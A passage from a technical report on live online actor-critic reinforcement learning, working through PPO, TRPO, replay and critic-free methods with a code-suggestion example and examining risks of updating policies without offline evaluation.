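# Online actor-critic reinforcement learning in live systems: the risks of updating a policy without offline evaluation

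## Background on learning in a live system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers usually train the program in a simulator or on stored data, then release the finished decision rule. In live learning, the rule keeps changing while it serves real users or controls real equipment, and each change is based on data from that use. Actor-critic methods, a large family of algorithms that includes the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), can learn this way. Each update then changes both the service users receive and the data available for the next update. If operators don't test the rule between updates, they discover an update's effects from what happens to users.

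### Rewards, policies and critics

Some code editors propose the programmer's next edit. Each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the editor either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a commercial system of this kind, and this report uses a simplified reward scheme from that post as a running example.

The *state* is the situation at the moment of decision: the code on the screen, the position of the cursor, and perhaps the last few edits. The *action* is to show the suggestion or to show nothing. The *reward* is a number the operator assigns to the outcome. In Jain's scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$.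 Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing exactly when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The program has to estimate $p$ for each state by showing suggestions and recording the responses, and programmers put up with the bad suggestions in the meantime.

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might show a suggestion 90% of the time after an opening bracket and 10% of the time in the middle of a comment. Showing some suggestions inside comments lets the system learn whether programmers accept them there. A policy that never shows any earns zero reward in comments and collects no such evidence. Researchers call deliberately trying uncertain actions *exploration*.

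Rewards arrive one after another, and the *return* adds them up, usually with less weight on later ones:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps after the first is weighted at about 35% of its full value. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first reward counts.

An actor-critic learner consists of an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, or value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a state under the current policy. Suppose the actor shows a suggestion and the programmer reacts. The learner compares what followed with the critic's estimate. If the result was better than the estimate, the actor becomes more likely to show suggestions in similar states, and if it was worse, less likely. The learner also uses this comparison to correct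 the critic. Because the critic's estimate takes the place of rewards that have not arrived yet, the learner can judge an action before the session ends. However, a wrong estimate can make the policy worse even when every recorded reward is correct.

### One-step and sequential problems

How much the critic must learn depends on whether actions change later states. In a *contextual bandit* problem, the learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) places the boundary between bandit and sequential problems where actions begin to influence future contexts. Researchers formalize sequential problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, and probabilities for the next state and reward that depend on the current state and action.

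Jain's objective averages the reward over states from a distribution $P(s)$ and actions from the policy. $P(s)$ does not depend on the policy, so under this formula the mix of coding situations stays the same whatever the model suggests. In a sequential problem, the policy changes the mix of states. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed systems, describes the suggestion service as a single-step problem and also discusses ride-hailing at Lyft. When Lyft assigns a driver to a rider, the driver moves, which changes the possible matches for later riders.

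Treating a problem as one-step is a modelling choice that can be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p = 0.30$ in some state. Showing a suggestion has an expected immediate reward of +0.05, so a bandit learner shows it. Now suppose each rejection carries a 2% chance that the programmer turns suggestions off, and that the rest of the session would have been worth 5 units of return. Showing the suggestion then reduces expected future reward by $0.70 \times 0.02 \times 5 = 0.07$, which is more than the immediate gain, so it is better to show nothing. The bandit learner cannot discover this because its data contain a −0.25 for the rejection but nothing for the hours afterwards, and programmers who turn the feature off drop out of the data.

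Many deployed learners are bandits or close to it. Jain's production reward is a little richer than the example because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to show more suggestions elsewhere in the code. In a pure bandit, the whole reward follows the action, so a critic only has to supply an average for comparison, and the errors that come from training one estimate on another cannot arise. When a company reports that its one-step learner improved in production, the result is therefore evidence about feedback and release cycles, but weak evidence about a critic that has to forecast an hour of driver movements.

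### What "online" means

The word "online" has two easily confused senses. In much language-model research, it means that the model produces fresh outputs during training instead of learning from a fixed collection of stored responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a procedure in which the model generates completions to prompts in a training set, a reward model (a second network that predicts human preferences) scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights. The DeepLearning.AI lecture *Basics of online RL* uses the term in this sense for training with PPO and a related method, group relative policy optimization. Customers need not see any of the outputs produced during this training.

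In live learning, "online" means that the data come from the policy's real use. For example, if the policy makes suggestions to programmers, each suggestion in the data was shown to a programmer, who either accepted it or wasted a second on it.

Whether a method is on-policy or off-policy is a related but separate distinction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines on-policy methods as those that improve the same policy that generates the data, and off-policy methods as those that learn about one policy from data that another produced. In a laboratory, a language model can train on perfectly on-policy data without anyone being exposed to it. This is harder in a live service because, as Jain points out, the samples in hand after an update belong to the previous policy, and getting fresh ones means deploying the new model to users. Reinforcement-learning researchers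 have traditionally been able to generate millions of trajectories from any policy at almost no cost, which Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence", but an operator who learns from real use cannot do this.

So a finding that "online" training beats "offline" training for language models is not direct evidence about whether live learning is safe. "Offline" is also ambiguous. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed log, while offline evaluation means judging a new policy before it acts in the live system. A system that learns live can use offline evaluation without offline learning.

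### From frozen policies to updating in place

Operators can run a learned policy in roughly four ways, which differ partly in how they use checkpoints and release gates. A *checkpoint* is a saved version of the model that engineers can test, deploy or restore, and a *release gate* is a test that a new checkpoint must pass before it serves users.

| Regime | What is tested | When | Who is exposed to a bad update |
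|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | The single policy that ships | Once, before release | All users, if the test missed a fault; no later updates add to the risk |
| Periodic retraining | Each retrained policy | Before each replacement, often months apart | Users of a faulty version, until the operator rolls it back or retrains |
| Frequent checkpoints with a release gate | Each checkpoint, against a fixed set of checks | Before each release, often hours apart | Users of a faulty checkpoint that passed the gate, until a rollback or a better checkpoint |
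| Updating in place | Nothing before use; monitoring sees only live results | After the update has begun to act | Whoever the service handles next |

Engineers have traditionally trained a policy extensively and then frozen it. Behdin and colleagues give as examples AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. They acknowledge that freezing has a safety advantage, because engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. But they reply that the world keeps changing, so performance follows a sawtooth pattern, declining until it crosses a threshold set by human experts and recovering when someone retrains the policy.

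The third regime is newer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours for Cursor's coding agent, in which each checkpoint goes through test suites before deployment.

More than one row can apply to the same system. RLinf's project documentation, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, describes a code-completion loop that updates the model immediately from accept and reject feedback and sends the new version back to the agent to collect more. An A/B test then compares the new model with the original on live users before the production release. The fourth row therefore applies to the programmers who supply the feedback, and the third to everyone else. Published accounts also don't always show which row applies. Jain reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours at Cursor and describes no test before each rollout, but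 a short company post could easily omit one, so we can't conclude that Cursor ran none.

Behdin and colleagues advise practitioners to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". They also recommend continual validation, monitoring and a *fallback policy*, a trusted rule that takes over if the learner misbehaves. Treating checkpoints as evolving is hard to reconcile with release gates, which need a fixed version to test. Engineers also need a fixed version to restore when they undo a bad update.

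### Judging a policy before it acts

Offline evaluation takes three forms, and each has a different blind spot.

With *logged data*, an analyst uses the record of what an earlier policy (the *behaviour policy*) did to estimate how the new policy would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation. The logged outcomes are real, but they exist only for actions that the earlier policy took. If it never showed suggestions inside comments, the log cannot be used to estimate how programmers would have received them. Rawat adds that "off-policy" only describes a difference between two policies and does not supply the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion. One of those assumptions is that the log records whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

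A *simulator* can try actions that no log contains and follow their consequences over many steps, but it is inaccurate wherever the engineers modelled the system badly. For robots, Behdin and colleagues mention friction, wear and sensor delays. For coding assistants, Jackson and colleagues find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. This is a serious problem in the running example, where the reward consists entirely of a person's reaction.

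A *test suite* is a fixed set of cases with a known standard of success. It is repeatable and quick, so it suits a release gate that has to run several times a day. It can show that a new checkpoint writes worse code than the last one, but not that programmers have started to find the suggestions annoying, unless someone has already thought of a test for that.

### Testing, speed and exploration

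An operator of a live learning system can separately set the amount of testing, the speed of updating and the amount of exploration. A poor choice for each causes a different kind of harm.

Suppose a service makes a million decisions an hour. If it picks a random action 1% of the time, it runs 10,000 small experiments on its users every hour. This exploration can lead to worse outcomes even if the policy never updates. Now suppose a faulty update goes out untested, and monitoring takes three hours to catch it. The service makes three million decisions before then. If the policy updates monthly, the damage is normally limited to those decisions. If it updates every ten minutes, eighteen more updates go out during those three hours, each trained at least partly on data that the faulty policy or its successors produced.

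Fast updates also have benefits. Jackson and colleagues value their short cycle because it keeps the training data on-policy or nearly so, and they warn that off-policy training raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A short cycle gets repairs out sooner too. But they report that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches, which limits how quickly a learner can usefully update.

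A learner that rarely retrains can still change its behaviour every round. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) presents algorithms that update their reward-based parameters on the order of $\log\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. With natural logarithms, $\log\log T$ grows only from about 2.6 at a million rounds to 3.0 at a billion. Between those updates, the algorithms keep revising lightweight statistics from the situations they have seen and the actions they have taken, and these revisions change which actions they select. A check run only at retraining would miss these changes. The result is for bandits with a linear reward model and does not directly cover actor-critic learners in live systems.

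Reducing exploration also has drawbacks. It means fewer experiments on users, but it leaves less data for later off-policy evaluation and can make mistakes permanent. For example, a learner might stop showing suggestions in a type of state after five straight rejections. If the true acceptance rate there is 40%, well above the 25% threshold, five straight rejections still happen about 8% of the time ($0.6^5 \approx 0.078$). The learner then withholds suggestions that programmers would have welcomed, and it collects no data that could correct the error.

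## How an actor-critic learner updates

PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of data, adjusts the critic and the actor on that batch, and then collects a new one. Each update has five steps: record transitions, compute a temporal-difference (TD) error for each, combine the errors into advantages, refit the critic, and change the actor. The hand calculation below applies these steps to a short part of a session in the code editor. The rewards follow the simplified scheme from the running example, and all other numbers are invented.

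### Collecting transitions

A *transition* records the state, the action, the reward and the next state for one decision. The learner also stores the probability the policy gave to the action, which it needs later to update the actor.

| Step | Situation | Action and its probability | Reward | Critic's estimate $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After an opening bracket | Show (0.90); programmer rejects | −0.25 | 1.0 |
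| 2 | Middle of a line | Show nothing (0.50) | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | Inside a comment | Show (0.10); programmer accepts | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Next line | Not yet chosen | | 1.0 |

The programmer keeps typing after step 3, but the batch ends there, so the learner uses the critic's estimate for step 4 in place of the rewards from the rest of the session. Real batches are much longer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, used 2,048 steps at a time for most of its simulated robots.

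### Computing TD errors

The TD error is the gap between the critic's old estimate and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three errors are:

$$\delta_1 = -0.25 + 0.9 \times 1.2 - 1.0 = -0.17$$
$$\delta_2 = 0 + 0.9 \times 1.0 - 1.2 = -0.30$$
$$\delta_3 = 0.75 + 0.9 \times 1.0 - 1.0 = 0.65$$

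If the critic were exactly right, the TD error for an action would on average equal the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows this, and also shows that the property fails when the critic is wrong.

This update can be wrong because $V(s_{t+1})$ is itself an estimate. Researchers call correcting one estimate with another *bootstrapping*. Suppose the programmer accepted the suggestion in the comment, found it misleading, and is about to turn the feature off. The true value of step 4 might then be 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the correct TD error would be $0.75 + 0.18 - 1.0 = -0.07$. The learner would make the action more likely when it should make it slightly less likely.

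### Estimating advantages

A single TD error uses one real reward and leaves the rest to the critic. The learner could instead add up the real rewards over several steps before turning to the critic. That reduces its dependence on the critic, but it also lets in more chance events that have nothing to do with the action. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages over all these horizons, and a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the longer ones get. The average simplifies to a discounted sum of TD errors:

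$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum is easiest to compute backward from the end of the batch. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the value used in the PPO experiments, $\gamma\lambda = 0.855$. The comment suggestion has an advantage of 0.65. The decision before it has an advantage of $-0.30 + 0.855 \times 0.65 = 0.256$, and the bracket suggestion has an advantage of $-0.17 + 0.855 \times 0.256 = 0.049$.

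| Action | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket suggestion, rejected | −0.170 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| Nothing shown | −0.300 | 0.256 | 0.285 |
| Comment suggestion, accepted | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

The choice of $\lambda$ changes the sign of two of the three advantages. At $\lambda = 0$, the learner makes the rejected bracket suggestion less likely. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the learner makes that suggestion slightly more likely, because it gets part of the credit for an acceptance two steps later. One session can't show whether the suggestion contributed to that acceptance. Over thousands of sessions, such coincidences average out, so engineers can treat variance as a problem of sample size.

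Schulman and colleagues warn in the GAE paper that a biased estimator can lead the learner to a solution that isn't a local optimum, even with unlimited data. When the full return is available, setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the bias that comes from an inaccurate critic. If a batch stops mid-session, some of that bias can remain, because all three columns above still include the critic's estimate for step 4.

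The discount factor adds a separate bias that even a perfect critic wouldn't remove. If the goal is total reward, setting $\gamma$ below 1 effectively drops consequences much further away than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is about 10 decisions at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If a bad suggestion leads a programmer to turn the feature off 200 decisions later, the lost reward has a weight of about 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and almost zero at $\gamma = 0.9$.

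### Fitting the critic

Next, the learner updates the critic using the batch. A common target for each state is the old estimate plus the advantage, which gives 1.049, 1.456 and 1.650 for the three steps. The learner then reduces the squared error $(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$. If the critic were a table and the update moved each estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, the estimate for the comment state would rise from 1.0 to 1.065.

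In practice, critics are usually neural networks, so changing the weights to fit one state also changes the estimates for others. A surprising acceptance in a comment can therefore raise the estimated value of states where nothing happened. The critic's targets also reflect the policy that collected the batch, so once the actor changes, the critic is estimating the value of the previous policy.

### Changing the actor

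The mathematical basis for the actor's step is the *policy gradient theorem*. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it for policies with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a network. If $J$ is the policy's expected performance, then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

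Here $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves performance fastest.

Changing the policy changes which states it visits, but the gradient in the policy gradient theorem has no term for that effect. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from states it reaches by running the policy, without a model of how the mix of states would shift. This is what makes learning from live data feasible. However, the theorem gives only the direction of the update at the current policy, not its size, and the data become less relevant as the policy moves away from the one that generated them.

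The action probabilities in each state always sum to one, so subtracting the same number from every action's $Q^\pi$ leaves the gradient unchanged. Subtracting the state's value turns $Q^\pi$ into the advantage and makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The learner computes this estimate by averaging $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$ over the batch. The update makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

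Sutton and colleagues also proved that a learner of this type converges to a locally optimal policy, under conditions that live systems rarely meet. The critic's form must match the policy's in a specific way, and its error must converge before every actor step. The environment must stay the same, and the step sizes must shrink towards zero. An operator who wants the policy to keep up with changing users can't let the step sizes shrink that far, so the proof doesn't cover live learning as people practise it.

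Strictly, the gradient is valid for only one step, because that step changes the policy and the batch then comes from a slightly older version. Discarding the data after each step would be wasteful, so PPO takes many steps on each batch. In the main robot benchmark, it passed over each batch ten times in groups of 64. For a batch of 2,048 time steps, that makes 320 gradient steps before any new data arrive. Schulman and colleagues report that taking many steps on the same batch with the plain policy gradient often causes destructively large updates.

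Their remedy uses the importance weight, the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability when the learner collected the data:

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any weight outside the range with the nearest limit. Take the comment suggestion, with a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.65, and a clip width $\epsilon$ of 0.2. As the probability rises to 0.12, the weight rises to 1.2 and this term rises from 0.65 to 0.78. Beyond 0.12 the term stays at 0.78. The gradient from this sample is then zero, so it provides no incentive to go further. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability would have ended at 0.08.

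The minimum in the formula matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose other samples push the probability of the comment suggestion down to 0.05. The weight is then 0.5, the unclipped term is 0.325 and the clipped term is 0.52. PPO uses the smaller term, whose gradient pushes the probability back up. Without the minimum, this correction would disappear. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO without the minimum performed extremely badly.

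The full objective adds two terms to the average clipped term, $L^{\text{CLIP}}$:

$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\,(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2 + c_2\,S$$

The squared error trains the critic in the same pass, which is necessary when the actor and the critic share a network. $S$ is the *entropy* of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Rewarding entropy keeps the policy exploring. The coefficient is usually small, and was 0.01 in the experiments on Atari video games. A policy that picks between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.325, compared with 0.056 for 99% and 1%. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore lowers the entropy term by less than 0.003, which a modest advantage easily outweighs.

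The evidence for clipping in the original paper comes from seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, a clip width of 0.2 averaged 0.82, while widths of 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Limiting the update therefore helped in these simulations, and the strength of the limit mattered. But the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes, so they don't measure how bad the policy became earlier in training, which users of a live service would experience.

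### What clipping doesn't limit

The policy can move past the clip range, although people often describe the clip as a limit on how much the policy can change. Suppose a single adjustable number sets the probability of showing a suggestion in comments, and the learner uses a step size of 0.2. The first gradient step raises the probability from 0.100 to 0.111. The weight is still inside the range, so the clip does not affect the next step, which raises the probability to 0.124. The gradient is then zero, but nothing brings the probability back to 0.12, the top of the range.

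In a network, the overshoot can be much larger because samples share parameters. Even after one sample's gradient is zero, gradients from similar samples can keep pushing its probability the same way. Wang and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the overall gradient points in a direction that would further increase the sample's weight (or decrease it, for a negative advantage). In a count over a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. They observed weights above 4 on almost all tasks, although the nominal ceiling was 1.2. For the comment suggestion, a weight of 4 would mean that its probability rose from 10% to 40% in one update.

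The nominal range is also an odd measure of change because it permits a fixed proportional change in an action's probability. As *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out, this means that the room for an action's probability to grow depends on how likely the action already was. The comment suggestion can gain 2 percentage points. The bracket suggestion starts at 0.90 and has a ceiling of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never stops it from rising. If it climbs to 0.99, the weight is only 1.10, but the chance of showing nothing falls from 10% to 1%, which removes most of the exploration in that state.

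The same feature matters for language models, which choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands, most with tiny probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a structural flaw in PPO because the clip restrains rare tokens too much and common ones too little. For example, a token with probability 0.001 reaches the clip's ceiling at 0.0012, a change that hardly affects the output.

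Actions that don't appear in the batch have no weight to clip. For example, a policy might choose between three lengths of suggestion with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, in a state where the batch contains only the 0.10 option. An update could change the probabilities to 0.10, 0.90 and 0. The recorded action's weight would be exactly 1, even though the policy would no longer choose the third option. Wang and colleagues use a similar construction to show that keeping the recorded weight within the range does not bound how far the policy as a whole can move.

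*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) argues that if the weights stayed within bounds, the policy's total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities) would be bounded too. That is correct when the bounds hold for every action, but Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest they often don't hold even for the recorded ones.

Even a perfectly enforced range wouldn't guarantee an improvement, because PPO doesn't correct errors in the advantage estimates. In the earlier example where the programmer was about to turn the feature off, the true advantage of the comment suggestion was −0.07, but the learner used 0.65. The clip would limit the resulting move in the wrong direction, not prevent it. The clip also applies to each batch separately, so many clipped updates can add up to a large change.

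Part of PPO's success may have little to do with the clip. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that most of PPO's gain in reward over its predecessor comes from details that appear only in code or as asides in papers. An operator who implements PPO from the published formula may therefore get a learner that behaves quite differently from the one in the benchmarks.

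Researchers have proposed several replacements for the clip. Wang and colleagues' version adds a rollback, a negative incentive that pushes a probability back once the policy has moved too far. *TROLL* (2025) uses a mathematical projection onto the set of permitted policies instead, and *BandPO* (2026) adapts the clip range to each action's probability. These researchers have a reason to stress the clip's faults because they are promoting alternatives, but anyone can check the arithmetic. *BandPO* also describes clipping as the dominant approach in language-model post-training, when developers refine a model after its initial training on text.

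### TRPO's trust region

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, directly restricts how much the policy can change. The policy gradient theorem leaves open how far a learner can change its policy using old data, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from that problem.

The *surrogate objective* $L$ estimates the new policy's performance using states visited by the old one. It is accurate for small changes and gets worse as the policies diverge. If the two policies choose differently with probability $\alpha$ at each step, $L$ correctly accounts for the first time they differ, so the error comes from runs in which they differ at least twice. The error therefore grows with $\alpha^2$, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.2 multiplies it by about a hundred.

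From this they derived a lower bound on the new policy's true performance $\eta$:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}, \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}$, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The bound uses its largest value over all states. A learner that maximizes the right-hand side at every update provably never gets worse. But at $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which makes the steps too small to be useful.

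The practical algorithm therefore differs from the theory. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, set to 0.01 in the robot experiments. The limit applies to the average divergence over visited states because a limit for every state is too hard to compute. The algorithm also has to estimate advantages, which the theory assumes are exact. The result is a well-motivated heuristic. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a worst-case limit on how much worse an update of this kind can make the policy, but this limit doesn't guarantee an improvement.

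The KL limit does catch changes that PPO's clip misses. The clip permits moving the bracket suggestion from 0.90 to 0.99, but that change has a divergence of 0.144, more than 70 times the 0.002 from moving the comment suggestion from 0.10 to 0.12. TRPO also checks the result of each step and shortens it if it breaks the limit, whereas PPO only removes the incentive to move beyond the clip range.

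However, a limit on the average change still allows a policy to change drastically in rare situations, and in a live system those may be the dangerous ones. For example, the bracket move satisfies a limit of 0.01 if bracket states make up less than 7% of the batch and nothing else changes. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" compared the average limit with the stricter limit on every state and found similar results, but the comparison was only feasible on a small pole-balancing task.

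Schulman and colleagues designed PPO because TRPO is complicated and doesn't work with some common network designs, including those where the actor and critic share weights. They also tested a KL penalty whose strength adjusts after each update, and its best setting scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping. Some PPO implementations also measure the KL divergence during an update and stop the update early if it gets too high.

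### Reusing old data

PPO and TRPO discard each batch after an update, which is wasteful when every transition comes from a real user. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) are off-policy methods that keep old transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on them many times.

They can do this because their critics estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of a particular action in a state. A stored transition records how the environment responded to an action, and that record remains usable after the policy changes. To build a target, the learner takes the stored reward and next state, asks the *current* actor for an action $a'$ there, and computes

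$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\ Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

SAC and TD3 both train two critics and use the lower estimate, since a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC's actor samples its actions at random, and SAC adds an entropy bonus to both the actor's objective and the critics' target. TD3's actor always picks the same action in a given state, so the learner adds noise to explore. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, which gives the critics' estimates time to settle. Engineers mostly use the two methods for continuous controls such as motor torques.

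Reusing stored transitions saves data but makes the actor's updates rely more on the critic. If the system has never tried the action $a'$ in that situation, the critic can only extrapolate its value. Neither method has a clip or a trust region in its standard form, so the actor can move quickly towards an action that the critics overrate. The stored transitions also describe the environment as it was when they were collected. If programmers accepted long suggestions in March and dislike them in June, a buffer that covers both months mixes old and current preferences.

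The PPO paper shows some of the trade-off by comparing PPO with an older replay method called ACER. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the better average reward over the whole of training in 30 games and ACER in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER did better in 28 games and PPO in 19. The average over training is arguably more relevant to a live service, because users are present throughout. But the games reset after every failure, so the result is weak evidence about which method is safer with people.

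### Learning without a critic

The oldest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, has no learned critic. It waits for the actual return and uses it in place of $Q^\pi$. Sutton and colleagues note that its gradient estimate is unbiased but that it learns much more slowly than methods with value functions. Its slow learning made it mainly a textbook algorithm for decades.

Critic-free methods came back into use with language models. A model typically receives one score after writing a whole answer, so a critic would have to predict that score from unfinished text. The critic is also often another large network that takes up memory. Critic-free methods instead compare several answers to the same prompt. In leave-one-out REINFORCE, the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and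 divides by the group's standard deviation. With four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 for the good answer and −0.58 for each of the others. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the learner then applies PPO's clipped objective. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clip limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens can increase more.

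Removing the critic prevents several kinds of error. The learner never trains one estimate on another, so a mistaken value can't spread from state to state. There is also no critic to lag behind the actor or overestimate the value of an untried action. The mistake in the worked example, where the critic estimated the value of the rest of the session at 1.0 instead of 0.2, can't occur.

Removing the critic avoids relying on a forecast that could be wrong, but a learner that then scores each suggestion separately ignores how that suggestion affects the rest of the session, as a bandit learner does. It could instead wait and use the return from the whole session, as REINFORCE does. Each suggestion then gets credit or blame for everything that happened afterwards, so the learner needs far more data to separate the effects.

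The other risks don't depend on the critic. A reward that measures the wrong thing still trains the wrong behaviour, exploration exposes users to bad actions, and each update changes the data for the next one. GRPO has the clip's weaknesses too, because it uses the same formula.

GRPO is difficult to use in live systems because it needs several scored answers to the same prompt. In a laboratory, a program can return to the same prompt repeatedly, but in live use a programmer normally sees one suggestion and reacts once. The operator must then get the other scores from a reward model or a test, or use a different baseline.

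Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much the answers differ. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Even if the 0.01 difference is scoring noise, the learner updates the policy as strongly as it would for the difference between success and failure.

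## The update cycle inside a live service

The worked example in the previous section began with a finished batch, in which every row had a state, an action, a probability and a reward. A live service has to build that batch from its own traffic. It makes a decision, logs it, waits for the user's reaction, groups the records into a batch, updates the model and deploys the new version, which makes the next decisions. A fault at any of these steps can spoil the training data while the service appears to run normally.

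### Logging what the policy did

Rawat considers Facebook's Horizon platform the clearest publicly documented example of this update cycle. Facebook used it for tasks such as deciding whether to send or drop a notification. For each decision, Horizon logs the state, the action, the probability the policy gave to that action, the other available actions, the next state and the time until the next decision. It stores business metrics, such as interactions, instead of a reward. It computes the reward at training time as a weighted sum of these metrics, so engineers can change the weights without collecting new data. A service that deploys several times a day also needs to log which model version made each decision, which Rawat's list doesn't include.

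If the log omits the probability, engineers may have to estimate it later. YouTube's engineers, for example, had to train part of their recommender to do this. Recomputing the probability with the latest checkpoint is wrong because it distorts the importance weight. Suppose the version in service showed the comment suggestion with probability 0.10, and a newer checkpoint gives 0.12. With the correct probability, the importance weight is 1.2, which is PPO's usual limit. With the recomputed one, the weight is 1.0, so clipping doesn't remove the incentive to raise the probability until it reaches 0.144, when it should have done so at 0.12.

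The log must also record the state as the policy saw it. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a ranking service that rebuilds its store of long user histories in batches, so the store lags behind live traffic. A later lookup could return a different history from the one the model used. Sona's pipeline avoids this by joining each training sample with the context from the moment of the decision. In the code editor, a state recomputed an hour later might include a count of the day's acceptances, and that count would already include the outcome the learner is supposed to predict.

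Even a correct record of the chosen action can be misleading if other software changes the action before it takes effect. In *OnRL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found this problem in a learner that sets the bitrate of live video. When a complex scene filled the sending queue, the video software multiplied the learner's bitrate by about 2.5 to clear it. When the scene was still, there was too little data to reach the chosen bitrate. In both cases, the learner would have credited its chosen bitrate with the results of a different one. To correct this, they added the gap between the chosen and actual bitrates to the state, and halved the weight of the reward when the gap was large. On a two-hour test trace, this cut the stall rate, a measure of how often the video freezes, from 2.56% to 1.14%, with slightly lower picture quality.

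### Waiting for the reward

A rejection often leaves no event to log, because the programmer keeps working. In RLinf's version of the code-completion loop, the plugin therefore reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

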